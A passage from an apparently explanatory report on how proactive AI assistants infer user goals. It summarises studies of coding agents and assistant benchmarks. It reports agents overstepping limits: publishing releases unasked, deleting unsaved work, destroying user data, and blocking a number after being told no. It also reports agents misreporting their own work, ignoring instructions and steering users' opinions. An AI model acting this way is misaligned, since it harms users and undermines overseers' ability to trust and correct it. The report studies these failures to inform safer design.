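Laidlaw and colleagues outline how a language model could be trained with an assistance game in which the actions are chat messages. One language model would play a user with a written task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The reward would depend on the task rather than on the simulated user's approval, so the assistant would gain less from fooling the user. It would also have a reason to ask questions when the user's first message left something out.

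This seems the most promising route to an office assistant, but it brings back two earlier problems. First, somebody has to write the hidden tasks, and anything they leave out, such as honesty, will be missing from the reward. Minecraft avoids this problem because the house plan fully defines success. Second, the simulated users have to behave like real ones. Recordings of five people were enough for a block-building game, but students procrastinate, change their minds and have conversations that the assistant never hears.

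An assistant can use some parts of the approach without solving the whole game. It can keep several goals on its list, including "none of these", and weigh an edit against all of them. When the student undoes one edit, the assistant can reconsider similar edits elsewhere, as the Minecraft assistant did with the wall. It can also fill in routine text and stop before a sentence that makes a claim.

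Developers can also follow Carey's advice without settling the dispute about deference. The word processor can keep the version history, and the operating system can shut down the assistant, whatever the assistant has inferred about the student's goal. Neither can recall an email sent to the co-authors, so a separate program should require the student's approval for actions like that, however confident the assistant is.

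## How often assistants misread users in practice

Programmers' sessions with coding agents provide a detailed record of how AI systems misread people, because programmers type out their requests and often complain when the agent does something they didn't want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 of these sessions from 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. About 60% took place in a code editor, where people tend to work closely with the agent, and the rest on the command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks.

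### Finding problems from complaints

The study counted a problem only if the developer objected to it or corrected it in the chat. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. It described each problem and copied out supporting quotations, which produced 29,896 candidates.

In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations supported each description and discarded 46% of the candidates. Some of these were criticisms of agent behaviour that hadn't bothered the developer. Others described a failure to do something that the agent may have done outside the chat log. This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed a random 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

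GPT-5.4 then sorted the episodes by type. An episode could have more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
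| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% |

Better goal inference would do little about the most common problem, since those developers had already said what they wanted.

In 44% of the misread cases, the request left an important gap, which the agent filled with a plausible guess. One developer working on a meme-sharing website asked whether they could paginate a page. The agent made the page load more memes as the visitor scrolled down and called this pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, so they had probably expected page numbers or a "next" button. Both designs are common, and the agent could have asked which one the developer meant.

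In another case, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides. The developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape, and had to get the change undone before anyone could look into the second slide. The agent had both misread the developer and gone beyond the request, which was only for an explanation. In 39% of the episodes where an agent went beyond the request, it had also misread what the developer wanted.

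The 44% figure is less certain than the 27%. When experts labelled 100 episodes, GPT-5.4 matched their final labels 84% of the time for the type of problem but only 72% for its cause. The experts' initial labels for the cause agreed with each other 65% of the time.

### What the percentages leave out

The 27% is a share of visible problems, not of sessions. It amounts to about 4,300 misreadings, or roughly one for every five sessions. Because one session can contain several, probably fewer than a fifth of sessions had a visible misreading.

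The true share could still be higher, because developers can fix the code themselves or give up without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study of one of their two datasets, which found that only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the final version. Developers drop code for many reasons, but many of these changes could be silent corrections. Some errors are also more likely to go unreported than others. People tend to speak up when an agent ignores an instruction or does too much, but they may quietly fix a small error in the code.

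Problems of all kinds became less frequent per message over the period. Misreadings made up a fairly steady share of them, with no significant trend in either code editors or the command line.

All these developers had told the agent what they wanted, at least in outline. A proactive assistant often has to work without such instructions, so the study probably understates how often it would guess wrong. But a proactive assistant can stay quiet when it isn't sure, while a coding agent has to act on each request.

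Agents can also infer too little. *π-BENCH* (2026) gives agents 100 tasks from five simulated professionals, such as a pharmacist and a trainee lawyer, who leave some of their requirements unstated. An agent gets credit for meeting an unstated requirement without being told, or for asking a question that brings it out, but not if the user has to volunteer it. The best agent, GPT-5.4, earned credit for 67% of the requirements, so users had to supply the other third.

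### What the mistakes cost

Most of the problems in the coding study wasted people's time or reduced their trust in the agent, and did no other damage.

| Cost to the developer | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Effort or trust only | 90.5% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.4% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% |
| None, or impossible to tell from the chat | 1.0% |

These figures cover every type of problem, and Tang and colleagues don't report separate figures for misread intent. The split between the first two rows is also uncertain, because GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts about severity only 64% of the time.

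Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of them the agent acted without authority. One agent published a software release without confirmation. Another rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't yet saved to it. In a third case, a developer wanted to let people log in without a password, and the agent changed the settings in a way that destroyed existing user data, then proposed changes that would have deleted the accounts again. The study classes this last case as breaking a constraint, not as misreading the developer, who had made the goal clear enough.

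The low rate of damage depends heavily on people watching the agent. Only 9% of the episodes show how the problem was resolved, and in 91% of those the agent fixed it after the developer objected. Agents caught their own mistakes in 3%. Damage also spread further when developers delegated more. Among episodes that caused damage, 39% of those on the command line affected the wider project or outside systems, compared with 14% of those in code editors. When an assistant works while its user is asleep, nobody is there to object, so the 90% figure may not apply.

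### Help that comes too early or goes too far

In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as proactive assistants to 50 fictional people. Each of the 400 scenarios was a series of four to six events, such as emails, calendar entries and payments. The researchers stopped the series at some point and let the model search the person's files and records. The model then took one action or none. Twenty trained annotators judged 8,000 of these responses, with one annotator per response, and gave reasons for any rejections.

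Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.9% of its responses acceptable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.8%, and the weakest model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 30.4%. Across all ten models, the annotators found these faults:

| Fault | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Too early | 22.0% |
| Too much | 14.7% |
| Too late | 7.5% |
| Too little | 7.2% |
| No help when it was due | 2.7% |

Of the 3,575 responses that the annotators rejected, 61% came too early, went too far, or both.

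These numbers depend partly on how the scenarios were written. Another model wrote them, with instructions to include at least one moment when help would be premature and one when it would be too late, and people then reviewed them. The 22% therefore doesn't measure how often an assistant would offer help too early in real use. The annotators also judged on behalf of fictional people, and Pei and colleagues note that help which suits one user may annoy another. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all ten faced the same scenarios. The two highest-scoring models also had the lowest rates of early and excessive help.

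Much of the difference in score between some models comes from how often they stay quiet. Gemini 3.1 Pro stepped in 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash at 623 moments that both models faced. Pro gained 6 points from help that the annotators accepted, but lost 21 points from moments when they had approved of Flash doing nothing. Stepping in more often isn't always worse, since the larger of two Qwen models did so 27 points more often than the smaller one and scored 14 points higher.

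### Recognising a need without permission to meet it

An assistant can be right about what someone needs and still have no authority to provide it. If a calendar shows a trip next week and the household records show that the family has run out of something they need for it, that is good evidence of a need and justifies a reminder. It doesn't establish whether the assistant may spend the family's money.

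In one HALO scenario, a stored permission allowed the assistant to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent that message, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning. These details would normally make a message more useful, but the annotator rejected Claude's message as excessive. Both models had looked up the restriction, so missing information about the need or the limit doesn't explain Claude's mistake.

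Overreach is concentrated in responses that carry out a task. Among rejected responses with good timing, 76% of these went too far, while 53% of reminders offered too little help. Telling assistants to "be more cautious" would therefore improve some responses and make others worse.

### Simulated users who can say no

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PARE-Bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the user and, unlike HALO's fictional people, can reply to the assistant. The simulated user has to move through phone apps screen by screen, as a person would, while the assistant watches and can read any app directly. When the assistant identifies a possible way to help, it proposes a plan and carries it out if the user accepts. The 143 scenarios include tasks such as scheduling, shopping and booking a cab.

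Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best success rates, both 42%. Claude succeeded at least once in four attempts on 61% of scenarios, but all four times on only 18%. These are 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better.

Users accepted 78% of Claude's proposals, but Claude succeeded in only 42% of scenarios. The two rates aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that accepted proposals often didn't lead to a finished task.

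The benchmark also gives some idea of how often a proposal is right but early. For example, an assistant might read a whole email about a meeting and offer to schedule the meeting when the user has seen only the subject and the first few words. A sensible user may ignore the offer and open the email first. Nathani and colleagues treat this response as a sign of bad timing. It followed 18% of Claude's proposals, while outright rejection followed 8%. For GPT-5, the figures were 23% and 7%.

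Many of these early proposals seem to have matched the user's goal. In about two thirds of the cases with Claude, the simulation ended before the user decided whether to accept. When users looked around and then decided, they accepted about 87% of the time.

The scores depend a lot on which model plays the user. On a subset of 50 scenarios, users played by GPT-5-mini accepted 80% of Claude's proposals, and Claude's success rate was 46%. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet played the user, acceptance fell to 50% and success to 26%. The 42% success rate is therefore a result for one pairing of assistant and simulated user, and real people vary at least as much as these models do.

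### From unwarranted action to unwarranted silence

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated Android phone with four fictional owners: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The agent sees a log of the owner's past behaviour, but not the profile that describes their preferences. In 64 of the 192 tasks, the agent gets no request and must decide whether to act, ask first or do nothing. The right choice in the same situation can vary between owners because their routines differ.

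Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall score, at 60%. Its success rates on the tasks without a request imply that it failed 20 of the 64. Chen and colleagues sorted those failures into four types:

- **Unwarranted action (60%).** Nothing in the situation called for help, but the agent opened a shopping app and started browsing without asking.
- **Unwarranted silence (20%).** The grandmother usually checks the Beijing weather in the morning. At 8:10 the agent did nothing.
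- **Trouble with the interface (15%).** The agent correctly inferred that it was time to delete old screenshots, but got lost in the gallery app.
- **Acting after a refusal (5%).** A text message said, "Hi, this is Bob, my new number." The agent asked whether it should act, and the developer said no. The agent then decided the message was spam and blocked the number.

There were only 20 failures, including just one of the last type, so the exact percentages mean little. But unwarranted action was three times as common as unwarranted silence, which fits HALO's finding that models tend to do too much.

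Other models tended to act too rarely. Qwen 3.5 397B stayed silent in 74% of the cases that called for silence, but acted in only 32% of those that called for action, compared with 71% for Claude. If the benchmark measured only restraint, an agent that never helped would get a perfect score.

### Three causes with different remedies

These studies often put different mistakes under one label. "Unwarranted action" in KnowU-Bench could mean that the agent inferred a need the user didn't have, or that it acted on a real one without permission. A proposal in PARE-Bench could have been rejected because it had the wrong goal or because it was too vague. To decide what to fix, a developer needs to know whether the assistant inferred the wrong goal, inferred the right one too early, or did too much about it.

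If a student deletes three sentences about older adults to withdraw a claim, an assistant that infers a page limit and trims the footnotes has the wrong goal. It needs better evidence, which it can get by looking something up or asking. In HALO, annotators accepted 59% of reminders when the model had read relevant files or records, compared with 41% when it hadn't. The gap shrank to 9 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the models and the situations.

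Asking questions helps only if the agent asks the right ones and uses the answers. KnowU-Bench also includes vague requests such as "order lunch for me today", and two thirds of Claude's failures on those tasks came from not clarifying enough. Yet Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions as Claude and did worse. Being more cautious about permissions wouldn't help the student either, because they might well approve the trimmed footnotes and still submit an abstract with a false claim.

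Now suppose the assistant correctly suspects that the student doubts the claim, but the student is still checking the data. An offer to rewrite the abstract would come too early. The assistant should keep its guess and wait until something changes, such as the student closing the data file and returning to the draft, then look again. A better model of the student's goals wouldn't fix the timing by itself, since the guess was already good. A fixed delay would be a crude solution, because assistants can also respond too late, as happened in HALO.

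Finally, suppose the student has decided to withdraw the claim. The assistant corrects the abstract and emails the co-authors to tell them. Its goal is right and its timing is reasonable, but it has done **too much**. The remedy is to limit what it may do without approval and prefer the smallest action that helps. In HALO, a smaller action would often have been enough. For 75% of the well-timed actions that went too far, annotators had accepted a reminder or some preparatory work from another model at the same moment.

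The "kitchen sneakers" message shows that writing the limit where the model can read it isn't always enough. A separate program could have compared the message with the permitted wording and blocked it. More accurate goal inference could make this problem worse, because an assistant that is more certain of what the student wants has more reason to act instead of suggesting.

How common each cause is depends on the setting. In the coding study, assistants misread the developer more than twice as often as they went beyond the request, and timing was rarely a problem because the developer had just asked for something. In HALO, about half of the rejected responses came too early and a third went too far, while annotators marked only 8% as irrelevant to the person's need. But each HALO scenario centers on a single need and includes planted evidence for it, which makes the goal easier to find than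 it would be on a real person's screen.

A single response can also go wrong for more than one reason. HALO's published rates imply that about 750 responses were both too early and excessive. Limiting the assistant's authority would not have fixed their timing, and many would still have been excessive if the assistant had waited.

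## How inferred goals can change what users want

An assistant that suggests goals can change what users want. If people adopt a suggested goal and act on it, their behaviour will match the assistant's guess whether or not the guess was originally right. Studies that count misreadings, however, treat the goal as something the user has before the assistant gets involved.

### The confirmation loop

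With the student's draft, the process might go like this:

1. The student deletes the three cautious sentences because they have begun to doubt the claim about older adults. The assistant gives the page limit a probability of 52% and proposes the goal "Bring the draft down to eight pages".
2. The paper really is too long, so the student clicks "Accept".
3. The assistant suggests five cuts. Each is reasonable, and the student accepts them all.
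4. The assistant counts the accepted cuts as evidence that the student wants a shorter paper, and suggests more.

Suppose the assistant assumes that a student who is short of space is twice as likely to accept a cut as one with a different goal. Each acceptance then doubles the odds that the student is short of space, and five of them raise the probability from 52% to 97%. But if the student would accept any sensible cut the assistant suggested, whatever their goal, the acceptances are no evidence and the probability should stay at 52%. This is a form of misspecification, because the assistant's model of the student leaves out the assistant's own influence.

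By the end, the student may still doubt the claim but not have returned to it, in which case the assistant is confident and wrong. Or an hour of trimming may have made reaching eight pages their main goal. The 97% estimate would then be about right, and asking the student would only confirm it, even though the assistant had helped create the goal.

Designers could weaken the loop by giving less weight to actions that followed a suggestion. They could also withhold suggestions in some sessions to see what the student does without them.

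### Finding a goal or being given one

Lam and colleagues noticed that people using Poppins in the lab were quick to confirm the goals it suggested. One participant had no goals until Poppins supplied some. Part of what it offered was "something that I need, but I just didn't know until I saw it". In the online study, someone who had written a series of short stories had never thought of joining them into one narrative, and was thrilled by the idea.

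The tool may have helped these people find words for something they already wanted, as a good editor might. Or they may have taken up goals that are easy for a language model to propose and serve. Lam and colleagues worry that people who rely on such suggestions might work only on problems defined well enough for a model to help with, or prefer goals that produce something visible over quiet reflection. The student could neglect their doubt about the claim for this reason, since thinking it through produces nothing visible, unlike writing eight pages.

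Users can see and override the objectives in Poppins, which gives them some protection. But a goal with a name and an "Accept" button may be easier to adopt than a hidden one.

An experiment could help separate the two readings. Researchers could ask half the participants to write down their goal before seeing any suggestions, and randomly assign which plausible goal the tool shows each participant. If people are recognising their own needs, they should turn down goals that don't fit, and both halves should end up with similar goals. If the tool is steering them, they should tend to accept whichever goal they were shown. Asking again a week later would show whether they still wanted the goal they had accepted. The Poppins studies didn't include such a test.

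People may be especially willing to adopt a goal when an AI suggests it. In an experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about with a partner labelled as either an AI or a human. They more often asked the partner to answer subjective, personal questions for them when it was labelled as an AI.

### Suggestions and opinions

Experiments on writing have measured this kind of influence more directly, though mostly on opinions rather than goals. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

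People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Both assistants shifted attitudes slightly, by 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable one and 0.19 for the critical one. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who didn't share it.

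The researchers made the assistant strongly one-sided to find out how much influence was possible, and they asked for people's opinions soon after the writing task. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large or lasting an ordinary assistant's effect would be.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence works by analysing 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and interviewing 19 new participants while replaying their writing sessions to them. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as bullying or loneliness, was associated with 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. For a topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of posts, that would mean about 50%. In text that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20% to 29%.

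These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the person had already written. Someone writing about bullying, for example, would get more suggestions about bullying. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and people with the critical one wrote more about harms such as addiction, so the assistant did have some influence on what people wrote.

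In the interviews, writers said they stopped to read each suggestion and decide whether they agreed, often before they had worked out what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". The student accepts the page limit for the same reason. Others disliked the suggestions and argued against them, so they still wrote about the assistant's topics. Most felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything.

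Reading the suggestions also took up much of the time that using them saved. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner.

The confirmation loop is harder to break because the assistant's suggestions also affect what users type themselves. The assistant could ignore every cut it had suggested and learn only from the student's own edits. But if its earlier suggestions had turned the student's attention to length, those edits would still partly reflect its influence.

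*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment that tracked people's views on universal basic income while an AI covertly argued for one side. The AI had little effect, which is good evidence against assuming that small shifts in the lab add up over months. However, people probably hold political views more firmly than they hold a plan for an abstract, so an assistant might still change what the student wants from the paper.

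### Writing that becomes more alike

AI suggestions affect writing style as well as opinions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States write about culturally specific subjects with and without AI suggestions. The Indian participants wrote in a more Western style when they had suggestions, and the suggestions improved their efficiency less than the Americans'.

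*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could use a chatbot, and about half of the 55 used it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without the chatbot. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. Since people chose how much to use the chatbot, some heavy users may have had no firm opinion to begin with.

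A second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with an expert's feedback on each, and compared the students' own revisions with those of three small commercial models. The students made modest changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. The models still shifted the essays somewhat when told only to correct the grammar.

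One student concluded that "perhaps" America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. When asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently enough to gain their benefits. Newer models may follow such instructions better. But an assistant with this habit could delete hedges from the student's paper while displaying the objective "Correct the grammar". The next time it looked for evidence of what the student wanted, it would then find more confident writing than the student wrote.

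Telling people that an assistant has values may make them more careful. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), participants saw an overview of an AI's supposed values before they wrote with its autocomplete suggestions. They relied on the suggestions less, although most were neutral towards those values. The overview may therefore have made people warier in general, without helping them pick out the biased suggestions.

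### Which preferences should count

If an assistant can change what a person wants, it is unclear which of the person's preferences it should serve. The basic assistance game avoids this question by assuming that the human's goal, θ, never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, θ stands for the person's whole state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the assistant's action can affect what it becomes:

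P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can be good by Monday's preferences and bad by Friday's.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first theory scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. The total over three steps is +100, so an assistant that adds up his reactions as they happen gets the highest score by making him a believer.

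Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count:

| What the assistant should maximise | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the preferences of that moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction with everything, by the person's final preferences | Ignores all earlier objections, so any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
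| Satisfaction by the person's initial preferences | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind or make the person unhappy later |
| Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have had without the assistant | Can't help the person develop better preferences, and can still reward some harmful influence |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how preferences would have developed | May leave the assistant almost nothing it can do |
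| Only the immediate reaction | Makes the assistant less capable, and still rewards influence that works at once |
| Satisfaction by one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still change the person |
| Outcomes that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as having no assistant | Often allows only inaction when the versions disagree |

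An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the drawback of initial preferences. A man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant serving his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

If the assistant served the student's Monday preferences, it would raise doubts about the claim on Friday even if a new study had resolved them on Wednesday. If it served the Friday preferences, it would approve a week of suggestions that had simply worn the doubts away. Most people would want it to respect a change of mind caused by the study but not one caused by the suggestions, yet the two could look identical in the model. Carroll and colleagues show that an influence can seem welcome instead of manipulative when a different story is told about the same mathematics, so a formula may not be able to determine which changes are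 legitimate.

The last answer in the table is very cautious, but it suits some of an office assistant's work. The student would probably want to know that the abstract and the main text disagree, whether or not they end up believing the claim, so the assistant can safely point that out. Removing caveats would fail the test, because a student who still had doubts would object.

An assistant can change people's goals without any incentive to do so. Poppins was not trained to win acceptances, yet its suggestions might still have shaped what its users wanted. Developers can create an incentive by rewarding an assistant when its suggestions are accepted, since it may then do better by making users more agreeable. Rewarding each suggestion separately limits gradual influence, but a short horizon can also hide the harm influence does. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which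 succeeds immediately and loses the reader's trust later.

They conclude that there may be no single correct objective when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

### What people accept and what they would endorse

A person's behaviour may not reflect what they would endorse on reflection, even if an assistant doesn't change their preferences. For example, if a learner accepts every completed answer, an assistant that learns from acceptances will infer that the learner wants answers and will provide more of them. If asked, the learner might say they wanted to be able to do the work themselves.

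Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, tested the possible downsides of such acceptance. They randomly assigned 900 people to write an essay in one of three ways. One group had to submit their own position and outline before the AI became available, then compare the AI's points with their own and rewrite the text in their own words. The researchers told the second group to use the AI's output with minimal changes, and gave the third group no AI. Everyone wrote a second essay without AI 15 to 20 minutes later.

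The analysis covered 659 people. On the second essay, those who had adopted the AI's output scored 0.38 points lower for reasoning, on a seven-point scale, than those who had never had AI. This is a small effect, about 0.28 standard deviations. Those who had started with their own position didn't score lower than those without AI.

Liu and colleagues point out that the two ways of using AI differed in several respects, including how much people planned, compared and rewrote, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. It also measured an immediate effect, not a lasting loss of skill. Participants accepted the AI's text because they were told to, so the study doesn't show how often learners would choose to. It does show a downside that wouldn't appear in a record of acceptances, where each accepted paragraph would count as a success.

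Stated goals aren't always a better guide than inferred ones, as Lai and colleagues' study of writing assistance showed. A learner might say they want to practise and then, the night before a deadline, sincerely prefer the answer. When stated and inferred goals conflict, an assistant has good reason to ask which to follow rather than assume that either should always take priority.

### Asking for the intention first

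An assistant can avoid suggesting a goal by asking for one before it starts. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Intent Assistant, which does this for people who get distracted at their computers. The user types an intention, such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions to make it more precise. The system then checks the screen every two seconds and scores, from 0 to 1, how far the activity departs from the intention. If the user seems distracted, it shows a gentle reminder, which they can dismiss or mark as mistaken.

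Over three weeks, twenty-two people used three programs: Intent Assistant, a simple reminder app, and one that only logged their activity. They were off task an estimated 10.4% of the time with Intent Assistant and 16.6% with the reminder app. With Intent Assistant, they also rated their activity as closer to their intentions (4.44 against 4.23) and felt more absorbed in their work.

A language model estimated the time off task, so part of the improvement could come from people learning what such a model counts as on task. Participants' own ratings also showed an improvement, though the difference in how well their activity matched their intentions was small. The study didn't include an assistant that inferred the goal, so it can't show that stating an intention works better than having one inferred.

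An assistant can still influence what users want when it asks them first. A clarifying question such as "What subject are you planning to study, such as math, history, or a language?" suggests some answers. People can also abandon a position they have just stated. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time.

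Still, if the student records a goal in their own words before seeing any suggestions, the assistant can compare later behaviour with it. If the student writes "decide whether the claim about older adults holds up" and spends the next hour accepting cuts, the assistant has a reason to mention the original goal. Without that record, the accepted cuts would simply seem to confirm the inferred goal.

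A stated intention can also go out of date. Suppose the student writes "get the paper down to eight pages", then begins to doubt the claim and opens the data file to check it. An assistant that holds the student to the page limit might treat this check as a distraction, even though it is the most important work of the afternoon. It would do better to ask whether the goal has changed.
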